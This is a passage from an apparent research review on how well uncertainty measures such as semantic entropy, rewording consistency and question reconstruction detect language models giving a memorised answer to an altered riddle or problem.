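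A model that makes up different tricks on different runs would be easy to catch. If four replies name the horse, three have the town straddle the date line and three count the days, the entropy is 1.09 nats, well above the maximum for two answers. Most of the wrong answers to Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles involved a trick of some kind.

The number of samples matters most when the recall rate is high. At a recall rate of 0.9, five samples all give the horse 59% of the time, but ten do so only 35% of the time. Lowering the temperature also makes unanimous answers more likely. If a single token decides the answer and the horse has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, all ten samples give the horse about 11% of the time. At temperature 0.5, they do so about 55% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best on trivia at a temperature of 0.5, because higher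 temperatures made the answers less accurate. That setting could hide much of the conflict in an altered problem.

Entropy can pick out errors across a set of altered problems only if it is higher when the recalled answer is the most common reply than when the right answer is. There is a reasonable argument that it would be. A model that registers the changed detail may almost never answer with the horse. A model that leans towards the horse still has "Monday" in its prompt, which should lead it to the right answer in some replies. Recall rates would then cluster near 0 and around, say, 0.7, and any noticeable disagreement among replies would be a good reason to suspect the majority answer.

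Average scores can't show whether a model switches between the recalled answer and the correct one when it is given the same riddle repeatedly. The models' mean score of 50.7% on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles could mean that they give the recalled answer about half the time on every riddle, in which case sampling would flag nearly all the riddles. It could also mean that each model always fails some riddles and always solves the others, in which case sampling would flag none.

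### How well disagreement finds ordinary errors

Researchers have tested these measures mostly on standard benchmarks, and none of the experiments below was designed around altered problems. The experiments show how well these measures detect errors in general, so they are relevant here to the extent that those errors resemble substitution.

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open models from 2022, and sampled ten answers to each question. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the largest model's samples contained an average of 3.9 different answers when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage in the prompt, the gap was smaller (1.8 answers against 1.3) and the AUROC was 0.77.

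CoQA is the better guide to altered problems, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. It also shows a limit of sampling. The ten sampled answers to each wrongly answered question had 1.77 distinct meanings on average. Since the minimum is one, at least 23% of these questions must have produced the same meaning in all ten samples, and semantic entropy can't flag those errors.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on larger models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, across five datasets and 30 combinations of model and task. Its average AUROC was 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking it whether the main one is true scored 0.70. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

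The questions in that test were hard for a different reason than altered problems are. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld them because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. Most of the errors were therefore probably due to missing knowledge. For reading comprehension, the researchers chose an older version of the SQuAD dataset, which lacks the unanswerable questions that its creators later added to induce mistakes. They excluded those questions on the grounds that such questions don't in practice lead to arbitrary answers. The excluded questions are closer to altered problems than any that were kept, and the reason for excluding them counts against the idea that a misleading question makes answers vary.

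One of the five datasets, SVAMP ("simple variations on arithmetic math word problems"), does contain changed problems, which its creators made by varying exercises from older collections. But the originals are routine school exercises rather than famous puzzles, and some variations leave the answer unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues also marked answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how many errors were answers to the original exercise.

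Arana and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 130 prompts with five samples each at temperature 0.7. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict format, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits. Four models gave 520 results:

| Five samples | Results | Errors | Error rate |
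|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement among the five samples was a strong warning of error. Flagging every such case would have caught 61 of the 101 errors and raised 38 false alarms. The dispute between this position and its main rival is about errors like the other 40, which repeated in all five samples.

The overall result is better than the results on the tasks most relevant here. AUROC was 0.96 on the strict-format instructions, but only 0.68 on mathematics and 0.66 on multiple choice, which are closer to puzzles and exercises. Arana and colleagues also report that answer instability performs about as well as semantic entropy, but they grouped answers by exact match for both, so the two measures were nearly the same by construction.

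When the samples disagreed, they also asked the model to answer again and reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, exactly the result expected if the second attempt corrected all 61 errors among the unstable answers and spoiled none of the 38 correct ones. When they gave every prompt a second attempt, accuracy was 100%, although the models had first answered only 60% to 82% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Results this clean may reflect a fault in the scoring, so they are weak evidence that a second attempt fixes the errors sampling detects.

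### Certain tokens, unstable answers

Supporters of this position can also point to cases in which token entropy is near zero but sampled answers still vary. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models of up to a billion parameters on five standard benchmarks. In 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether the answers were right or wrong. On one question whose correct answer was B, a model with half a billion parameters answered D with a token entropy of zero. Five sampled answers to the same question were D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.92 bits.

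The two measurements are hard to reconcile if they describe the same prompt. Mudgal attributes the low entropy to tokens with a probability above 99.9%. A model that gives D that probability would give a different letter in three of five attempts about once in every hundred million sets of five. The two measurements may have used different prompts or settings, but Mudgal doesn't explain the discrepancy. The example would be easier to understand if the model wrote out its reasoning, because each trace could then lead with near certainty to a different final letter.

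The study has other problems. It used only 20 to 50 questions per combination, and some models scored between 0% and 8% on questions with two options, far below chance. This suggests the software often failed to extract their answers, which could also have made the samples seem to disagree more than they did. Mudgal used semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass to a larger model, and in the best cases accuracy rose by 50 percentage points. But on one dataset the system passed on 80% of the questions, and a better model would have raised the score however the system chose them. The small model Gemma3-1B was consistent even when wrong, so semantic entropy almost never flagged its answers.

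*Second Guess* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tests whether an answer is stable by changing the options instead of sampling repeatedly. It asks a multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time, and abstains if the model's choice changes in any way. The paper tested four models of between 2 and 8 billion parameters, with no written reasoning, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Its main measure, *composite risk*, is the share of questions that the system either gets wrong or abstains on when the model's first answer was correct. The method lowered composite risk from 40.3% to 29.4%. Asking the model to check its own answer lowered it to 32.6%, and abstaining when token entropy was high lowered it to between 34.7% and 36.6%, depending on the prompt.

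When the models changed their answer, they rarely chose "I don't know" and mostly switched to another option, so the extra choice worked by disturbing their answers rather than by getting them to admit ignorance. Across all four models, the answer changed on half of the questions they had first answered incorrectly (322 of 644) and on 16% of those they had answered correctly (149 of 956).

Wrong answers were more likely to stay the same on the easier benchmarks. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 41% of them did, compared with 63% on CommonsenseQA and 67% on QASC, where the models did much better. Altered problems tend to be easy once a model takes them as written, so the higher figures may be more relevant.

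The most encouraging result for this position comes from models with extra training. Aravindan and Kejriwal trained two of the models further on questions from each benchmark and then tested them on that benchmark. After this training, abstaining on high token entropy lowered composite risk by only about one percentage point, which they attribute to the trained models' greater confidence. Second Guess still lowered it by eight, so wrong answers still tended to change under a small disturbance. The same might hold for familiar problems, although training on thousands of different questions differs from seeing one riddle many times with the same answer.

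### Rewording the problem

If the familiar wording triggers the recalled answer, changing the words may disturb it more than sampling does. Perturbation consistency measures this. For K versions of the same problem,

PC = (number of pairs of answers that agree) ÷ (K(K − 1)/2).

Bao and colleagues use seven versions of a problem, which make 21 pairs. Among other changes, they rephrase the problem, reorder its premises, set it out as a dialogue and translate it into Chinese. In one of their examples, the seven answers were E, A, E, A, none, A and none. The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three. Missing answers never count as matches, so 4 of the 21 pairs match and PC is 4/21, or 0.19. The uncertainty score is 1 − PC, or 0.81.

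They asked whether such scores reflect how hard a problem is, measuring difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. They took 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. The table gives rank correlations with difficulty, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. The last two columns combine both collections.

| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
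|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency (1 − PC) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Both measures of disagreement between answers tracked difficulty about twice as well as mean token entropy. This gap is consistent with dilution, since Bao and colleagues averaged token entropy over the whole response, including the reasoning and formatting. The comparison isn't quite even, because they had the disagreement measures for four models per collection and the other signals for eight.

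An altered problem that most models fail counts as difficult by this definition, even if people find it easy, so its answers should be unstable, which would help detect substitution. But the last column weakens that inference. Among problems that a model got wrong, semantic entropy had almost no relation to how many other models also got them wrong. Substitution errors are likely to be shared, because many models have learned the same puzzles, and these results give little reason to expect shared errors to look more uncertain than others.

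Another of their examples is more relevant to altered problems than the averages are. The task is to find the square of x + 2, given that the square root of x + 2 is 2, and the answer is 16. The model chose the wrong option on the original wording and the right one on all seven rewordings. Because its answers to the rewordings agreed, PC was 1 and the uncertainty score was zero, even though its original answer was wrong. If rewording an altered problem stops a model from giving the familiar answer, its answers to the reworded versions will agree on the right answer, and the uncertainty score will again be zero, indicating complete confidence.

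The remedy is to compare the answer to the original wording with the answers to the rewordings. If a model answers "the horse" to the Monday version and "count the days" to seven paraphrases, the difference is clearer evidence of substitution than any split among ten samples could be. Light paraphrases may not be enough, though, because a dialogue about a cowboy who arrives on Friday is still recognisable as the riddle. Even Malek and colleagues' complete changes of setting left many errors.

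A language model usually does the rewriting too, and it could change Monday back to Friday. Bao and colleagues guard against changes of meaning by having a model check that each version poses the same task as the original. On an altered problem, that check depends on the checking model detecting the detail that the rewriting model may have missed.

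## The case that recalled answers are confident answers

Sampling and rewording expose a recalled answer only if the model sometimes gives a different one. The opposing view is that it seldom does.

The argument starts with training, which adjusts a language model to give a high probability to whatever token comes next in its training text. If the cowboy riddle appears there hundreds of times, always with the horse as the answer, the model fits the text best by giving the horse a probability close to 1 after the riddle's words. The Monday version repeats nearly all of those words. Unless the changed word has a strong effect, the model still gives the horse a high probability, ten samples agree on it, and the entropy is as low as for a correct answer.

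A simplified calculation shows how strong that effect has to be. Let a be the amount by which the familiar wording raises the log-odds of the horse over the calendar, and b the amount by which "Monday" lowers them. Then

P(horse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If a and b are equal, the two answers are equally likely and the entropy is highest. If a is 5 and b is 2, the horse has probability 0.95, the entropy is 0.19 nats, and there is about a 62% chance that all ten of ten samples give the horse. The probability stays between 10% and 90% only if a and b are within about 2.2 of each other, so uncertainty reveals the error only when the two effects are nearly equal.

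Repeating the riddle in training should raise a. The value of b depends on how well the model uses the details in its prompt. This also improves with training, so the argument doesn't show which effect is stronger. GPT-5's errors on the altered clinical cases suggest that b varies, since the model ignored the changed findings in some cases and detected them in others.

### Errors that every sample repeats

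Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy has this weakness. They designed it for arbitrary errors and exclude misconceptions learned from false training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Substitution looks most like a failure of generalisation, because the horse is the right answer to the riddle in the training text, but the model applies it to a different problem.

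They also argue that arbitrary errors make up a large share of all errors. In their tests, semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, even though the classifier can also detect other kinds of error. This is reasonable evidence about the trivia and other short questions they used, but altered problems could produce a very different mix of errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that sampling misses. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. So as models grow,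 sampling can't detect a rising share of their remaining errors.

If this trend were strong, semantic entropy should work worse on larger models. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline between 7 and 70 billion parameters, although they tested older models and a wider range of questions.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions. The last row is for a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations.

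| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on similar questions | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. When all the samples agree, the entropy is zero or close to it, and no correct answer can score much lower. The other rows are more informative, because the definition doesn't force those methods to do worse on self-consistent errors. Token probability's AUROC also drops, which shows that these errors tend to be high-probability answers as well as repeated ones.

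The low temperature may have made some errors look more stable than they are, because it makes unanimous samples more likely. Some errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent could have a competing answer that would appear at a higher temperature.

It is also unclear whether repetition in training caused these errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that possible causes include common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. They found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Recalled answers should overlap more than this, because different models learn the same famous riddles. The low overlap suggests that most of these errors are specific to one model, so although they show that stable errors exist, they don't show that familiar text produces them.

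### What agreement can measure

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a more general criticism in *Position*. They argue that most uncertainty measures for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups without information about which group is right. Semantic entropy does this explicitly by grouping replies with the same meaning. Other methods build a network of similarities between replies and use its structure to estimate the number of distinct meanings.

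Refining these methods may not help detect substitution, because unanimous replies score zero whether they are right or wrong, and a more accurate grouping step would not change that score.

Chen and colleagues also apply the argument to asking a model whether its own answer is true, but it is less convincing there. Their evidence is a plot of one model's internal activations, in which answers the model rated likely to be true are separated from those it rated unlikely. That separation doesn't show that the ratings are unrelated to correctness. In Tan and colleagues' test, the same kind of self-judgement had an AUROC of up to 0.75 on errors that semantic entropy could not detect at all. Chen and colleagues exempt three approaches from their criticism: token entropy, comparisons between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

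They also show that uncertainty measures often disagree about which questions are uncertain. On a set of science questions, they listed the 10% that each of three measures rated most uncertain. For each pair of measures, only 8% to 22% of the questions on either list were on both. If the measures were unrelated, the overlap would be about 5%. A recalled answer could therefore look certain on one measure and doubtful on another, so if semantic entropy failed to detect it, another signal still might.

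Defenders of these methods can cite their high AUROC on standard benchmarks. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate such averages, and that a measure can do well overall while giving its best scores to the most dangerous errors. That is possible, but its importance depends on how many errors are confident. They provide no new count and rely mainly on earlier work that measured this.

### Confident errors about facts that a model knows

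Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) did that earlier work in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which tested whether a model can give a wrong answer with certainty when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *HACK* with more prompts and a check on the models' knowledge. Both papers use factual questions, but they are relevant here because substitution is also an error a model makes despite having what it needs to answer correctly.

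To find out what a model knows, *HACK* asks it each question six times, once taking the most likely token at every step and five times at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed this test on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google. Few questions got a mix of correct and incorrect replies.

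The next step is to ask the known questions again after a different introduction. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one introduction is a child's request for help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes a hard test that a weaker student only needs to pass. *HACK* adds personas, plain requests for accuracy and a set of 56 prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. With these introductions, the models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

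*HACK* tests whether "known" and "unknown" are real categories by adjusting the models' internal activations towards the pattern they show when answering correctly. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction, although the adjustment left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* both measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. They call an answer certain if its score passes a cutoff, chosen to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that 10% to 40% of the errors on known facts were certain. The range in *HACK* is 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

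Errors made with high certainty are common, but between 57% and 91% of errors on known facts fell below the certainty cutoff, where a warning system using the same score would have flagged them. This partly supports the view that uncertainty reveals such errors.

The cutoff can also be low. For the base version of Mistral 7B, with the child's introduction, the cutoff was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors passed it. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.55 is hardly certain in the everyday sense. The version trained to follow instructions provides stronger evidence, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

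First-token probability may also overstate certainty when the right and wrong answers begin alike. Gemma 2 9B, for example, answered "pentagon" instead of "pentahedron". If the first token covers only "pent", its probability is little guide to which word will follow. Semantic entropy avoids this problem. It put 20% of base Mistral's errors on Natural Questions above the cutoff, compared with 40% for first-token probability. The instruction-tuned version showed no such drop, with 31% and 29%.

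These confident errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they are not just noise around the cutoff. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts shared 18% of their combined questions, compared with 6% for randomly chosen errors. But if the two sets were the same size, only about three in ten of the confident errors under one prompt were also confident errors under the other, so changing the prompt's introduction removed most of them by changing either the answer or its certainty. This is encouraging for methods that vary the prompt, though an introduction is easier to change than the familiar wording of the problem itself.

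These rates are hard to apply to altered problems, mainly because memory plays the opposite role there. In *HACK*, an irrelevant introduction disrupts the model's recall of a right answer it has learned, whereas in the Monday version of the riddle, recall works and supplies the wrong answer. It might be better to compare such answers with the correct answers in *HACK*, which were generally more certain than the errors. If a recalled answer is as certain as an ordinary remembered fact, more than 43% of substitutions could pass the cutoff. But many correct answers to known questions fell below it, so recall doesn't guarantee certainty.

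### What low entropy guarantees

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to trust low entropy on ordinary questions. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, they prove that a confident answer is probably right if a question has one correct answer and the model performs well on average. They measure the model's loss on a question as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is near zero if the model is confident and right, and large if it is confident and wrong.

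Suppose that the entropy of the model's answers is at most δ. Its favourite answer must then have at least some probability γ, and the closer δ is to zero, the closer γ is to 1. If the favourite is wrong, the correct answer can have a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the loss is at least −log(1 − γ). A model with a low average loss can't afford many losses of that size. If L is the average loss and q is the share of questions on which entropy is at most δ, the theorem says that

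P(the confident answer is right) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × q).

For example, if γ is 0.95, which corresponds to an entropy of about 0.2 nats, a confident error has a loss of at least 3.0 nats. If the average loss is 0.1 nats and the model is confident on 80% of questions, at least 96% of its confident answers must be right.

Altered problems usually meet the assumption of a single correct answer. The Monday riddle is an exception if a lenient answer key still accepts the horse as a possible explanation. This exception matters because Tomov and colleagues found that the uncertainty measures they tested did little better than guessing on questions with several valid answers. On TriviaQA, where questions normally have one valid answer, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 at ranking questions by loss, on a scale that can be read like AUROC.

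The theorem also assumes that confident answers are common. If they were rare, a large share of them could be wrong without raising the average loss much. The argument for recalled answers depends on this assumption too, since it implies that models should be confident even on altered problems.

The assumption about average loss fails on altered problems. Suppose they make up 1% of all questions and the model gives the correct answer to each a probability of 1%. The loss on each is 4.6 nats, but together they add only 0.046 nats to the overall average. The average can still be 0.1 nats, and the 96% guarantee still holds for confident answers as a whole, even though every confident answer to an altered problem is wrong.

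The theorem gives no useful guarantee when applied to the altered problems alone. With an average loss of 4.6 nats and a confident answer every time, the formula gives a lower bound of −54% on the share of correct answers. Training can even widen the gap between the original and altered problems, because learning the familiar riddle thoroughly lowers the loss on the original and may raise it on an altered version that is too rare to affect the overall average.

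### Entropy during recitation

Studies of memorised text give some direct support to the first step of the argument, that repetition makes a model certain. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia models the beginnings of passages from their training data and compared the passages the models continued word for word with those they didn't. Token entropy was lower during the memorised continuations. It fell as these began and rose sharply when a model started to produce text it had not memorised. Larger models had lower entropy overall.

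Shim (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case in a famous book. Shim gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 excerpts of different lengths from the openings of three books and measured the entropy of the next token. The table gives the averages in bits.

| Tokens of context | *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | *Ulysses* | Kant's *Critique of Judgement* |
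|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| 9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 600 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

Shim calls the near-zero values for *Alice* an *entropy collapse* and takes them as strong evidence that the model memorised the book. Shim did not check this by having the model recite the book, and simple or repetitive prose would also lower entropy. The result for *Ulysses* makes simple or repetitive prose a less likely explanation. Joyce's prose is hard to predict, but Llama was almost as certain about it as about *Alice*, while two smaller models were much less certain.

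The model had almost no certainty after three words of *Alice*, and most of the drop in entropy came between 3 and 90 tokens. Many riddles are about 30 to 90 tokens long, so their full text could be enough to cue recall. But Shim used only unaltered excerpts, so the experiment doesn't test the second step of the argument, that entropy stays low after someone changes a word.

Other evidence seems to count against the idea that recalled answers are confident. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested models on sentences from medical abstracts, some of which were in the models' training data and others of which appeared after training had ended. The models had to classify the causal claim in each sentence, for example as a direct cause or a mere correlation. For the Pythia and GPT-J models, average entropy over the four options was between 1.32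 and 1.35 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39, and it was high for both sets of sentences. Accuracy hardly differed between the two sets either.

This finding doesn't contradict the studies of recitation. The models had to choose a label that the training text didn't supply, and most did no better than chance. The researchers also note that one appearance in the training data doesn't mean a model has memorised a sentence, and they cite work finding that reliable memorisation takes more than a hundred repetitions. A famous riddle, by contrast, appears many times, usually with its answer. The study is better evidence that having seen a text doesn't by itself make a model confident about a new question on it. The Pythia models also had slightly higher entropy on paraphrases than on the original sentences.

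Training a model to follow instructions can also make it more confident, whether or not the problem is familiar. The same study included Dolly, a family of models made by giving Pythia this kind of training. The Dolly model built on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia was much more certain than the original, with average entropy of 0.53 nats rather than 1.32, but it was no better at the task, with accuracy of 21% rather than 23%. Most people use models that have had similar training, so some of these models may give a recalled answer confidently for reasons unrelated to how often the puzzle appeared in their training data.

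Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) report in *Retracing the Past* that token entropy rises and stays high for several tokens just before memorised text appears. Measuring uncertainty only within a recalled answer could miss a similar rise before it.

### Testing altered problems directly

None of these experiments used altered problems, so they don't show how large a and b are. We can't estimate them from descriptions of a model's tone either. Chen and colleagues, arguing that larger models won't solve the problem, say that training on human preferences encourages an authoritative tone, and then warn of errors that are internally consistent. An authoritative tone and internal consistency are separate properties. A model can explain the horse in six replies and count the days in four, and sound equally sure in all ten. Its tone would suggest complete confidence, but its semantic entropy would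 be close to the maximum for two answers.

A direct test would sample many replies to each altered problem and measure the share that give the recalled answer. If recalled answers are confident, that share should be close to 1 for most problems the model gets wrong, and the entropy of its replies to those problems should be no higher than for problems it gets right. Shares spread between 0.3 and 0.8 would favour the view that uncertainty reveals the error.

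Fascendini and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both sampled each altered problem several times, so some of the necessary replies already exist. Checking each problem's replies for the recalled answer would show how often a model gave the same wrong answer every time. The riddle replies were sampled at a temperature of 1, which avoids the artificial agreement that low temperatures produce. Measuring stated confidence would require new runs, because the models gave only an answer and a one-sentence explanation for each riddle.

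## The case for checking which question was answered

A detector can ignore how confident a model is in a recalled answer if it can identify which question that answer addresses. A model that gives the horse a probability of 0.95 on the original cowboy riddle is justified in its confidence, because the horse is right. If it treats the Monday version as the same riddle, it may be just as confident, and that confidence would still be justified for the original. Comparing the question it answered with the one it was given might expose the error, which recalibrating its confidence would not do.

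*Answering the Wrong Question* calls this idea the *query misalignment framework*. Let q be the user's question and q* the question as the model interprets it. The model gives an answer y with probability p(y | q*) rather than p(y | q). Uncertainty metrics measure the spread of p(y | q*), whereas under this framework the system compares q* with q and abstains if they differ.

The framework covers questions that have no known answer, lack a necessary detail, have an unclear aim, contain a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. A model that answers any of these has in effect filled in or changed part of the question. Altered problems aren't on the list, but they fit the framework well because the question the model answered exists in its training text.

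The same thing can happen with ordinary exercises. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem in which a deadline of June 1, 2021 is two days away, and the question is what the date was a month ago. The correct answer is April 30, but ChatGPT subtracted a month from the deadline and answered May 1. That would be correct if the question had asked for the date a month before the deadline, and a language model that saw only ChatGPT's working reconstructed that question.

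### How Trace Inversion works

*Trace Inversion*, the method that *Answering the Wrong Question* introduced in April 2026, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A second prompt shows the model only the reasoning trace and asks it to reconstruct the initial question without answering it.
3. Three methods compare the reconstruction with the original. The first measures the similarity of their text embeddings. The second asks the language model whether the two convey the same framing, intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, a separate model with 8 billion parameters, to judge whether the original supports everything in the reconstruction.
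4. If at least two of the three find a mismatch, the system abstains.

The tests covered four open models and nine datasets. The main measure was *abstain accuracy*, the share of questions on which the system answered when the model's answer was correct or abstained when it was wrong.

One of the five baselines used token probabilities, and another asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct. A third, Reflect, asked the model whether its answer was true. Cooperate had the model review its answer in the role of several experts. Compete gave the model passages supporting other answers and abstained if the model usually changed its answer.

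Trace Inversion had the highest abstain accuracy in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. On average, it beat the strongest baseline by 8.7 percentage points. The table gives abstain accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, in percent.

| Dataset | Content | Trace Inversion | Compete | Token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 72 | 69 | 74 | 71 |
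| GSM-MC | School mathematics | 85 | 75 | 71 | 68 |
| UMWP | Mathematics, some unanswerable | 79 | 66 | 51 | 60 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | Linked facts | 79 | 51 | 33 | 47 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 71 | 67 | 55 | 51 |
| QuAIL | Reading, some unanswerable | 72 | 49 | 40 | 32 |
| Misconceptions | Popular errors | 67 | 67 | 46 | 45 |
| Propaganda | Persuasion in news articles | 73 | 70 | 64 | 65 |
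| BBQ | Stereotypes, some unanswerable | 67 | 49 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | | 74 | 62 | 54 | 53 |

The other two baselines, Reflect and Cooperate, averaged 56% and 51% on this model.

UMWP is the closest of the nine to altered problems. It consists of exercises from other collections, changed so that they have no answer. A model that answers one anyway may have put back what was missing and solved something like the original. Trace Inversion's 13-point lead over Compete on UMWP is therefore encouraging, but the originals are ordinary exercises rather than famous puzzles.

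### How strong the comparison is

Abstain accuracy is hard to interpret without a reference point. A system that always answers scores the same as the model's own accuracy, and one that always abstains scores the remainder, so one of them must reach at least 50%. The baselines don't include either policy. Token probability scored 33% on Knowledge Crosswords, so reversing its decisions would have scored 67%. Some of Trace Inversion's 85% on GSM-MC could come from answering questions that are easy for the model.

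The formula for the token-probability baseline may also be wrong. At each position, it averages the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. That average is highest when all five are equally likely, and it falls as the model becomes more certain. It is −1.6 if each token has a probability of 20%, but −5.5 if one has 99.6% and the others have 0.1% each. A baseline that used this formula would give higher confidence scores when the model was less certain. The formula may just be a misprint, though, because the score is always negative and the thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.99.

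More importantly, none of the baselines samples several answers to the same prompt. Semantic entropy, token entropy and perturbation consistency (agreement across rewordings) are all missing. Of the baselines included, Compete comes closest, because it tests whether the model keeps its answer under pressure. The results therefore don't show that checking which question was answered works better than the best-developed uncertainty methods.

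The baselines also judged answers that the models gave without written reasoning, while Trace Inversion judged answers that came with it. When *Answering the Wrong Question* added a reasoning prompt to the baselines, their average scores fell by about two points, so this difference doesn't explain Trace Inversion's lead.

### Two ways to reach the horse

Suppose a model answers the Monday version with this trace: "The cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. Friday must be his horse." The reconstructed question will have the cowboy leaving on Friday, so comparing it with the question the model was given can reveal the mismatch with Monday.

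Now suppose the trace begins, "The cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. This is a classic riddle, and Friday is the name of his horse." The easiest way to reconstruct the question is to copy the first sentence. The reconstruction then matches the original, and the system gives the recalled answer. The reconstructing model might instead give more weight to the remark about the horse and produce the familiar riddle, which would reveal the error, but the prompt contains no instruction to discount a restatement.

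Reasoning models often restate the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found restatements at the start of 71% to 86% of reasoning traces from three open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of these models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 500 problems wrong, and 357 of those traces began with a restatement. Some of these restatements may have been incorrect, in which case a reconstruction could still expose the error.

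Restating the question may also prevent some errors. When Hao and colleagues inserted a restatement into failed traces, two reasoning models solved an extra 8 to 10 percent of the problems. A trace that mentions Monday may therefore be less likely to end with the horse, but Trace Inversion will probably miss the error if it does. Such errors may be common in medicine, since GPT-5 noticed the changed findings in most of the altered clinical cases it got wrong.

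The model in the second example interprets the question correctly, so q* equals q. The error arises between q* and the answer, so comparing the two questions can't detect it. RCoT, a method from Xue and colleagues, also reconstructs a problem from its solution, and they tested it on 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers. In 45 of these, ChatGPT had overlooked a condition, invented one or misread the question, and RCoT found the cause in 26 of those 45. It found none of the other 55 errors, which included mistakes in calculation and logic.

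One remedy is to remove the restatement before reconstructing the question. Hao and colleagues trained a classifier that recognises traces with a restatement about 91% of the time, and a developer could use a similar one to decide which traces to trim. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) instead uses a reconstruction prompt that replaces the names of people, organisations and places in a search agent's queries with tags, which makes the original question harder to copy. Hiding the days in the cowboy riddle would not help, though, because the day is the detail that changed.

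Another remedy is to ignore the trace and reconstruct the question from the answer. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) shows a model several examples of an answer followed by its question, then gives it a new answer and asks for the question. It repeats this five times at rising temperatures and averages the embedding similarity between the original question and the reconstructions. Given the answer "Friday is the name of his horse", a model would very likely produce the familiar riddle, even if the trace had restated the Monday version.

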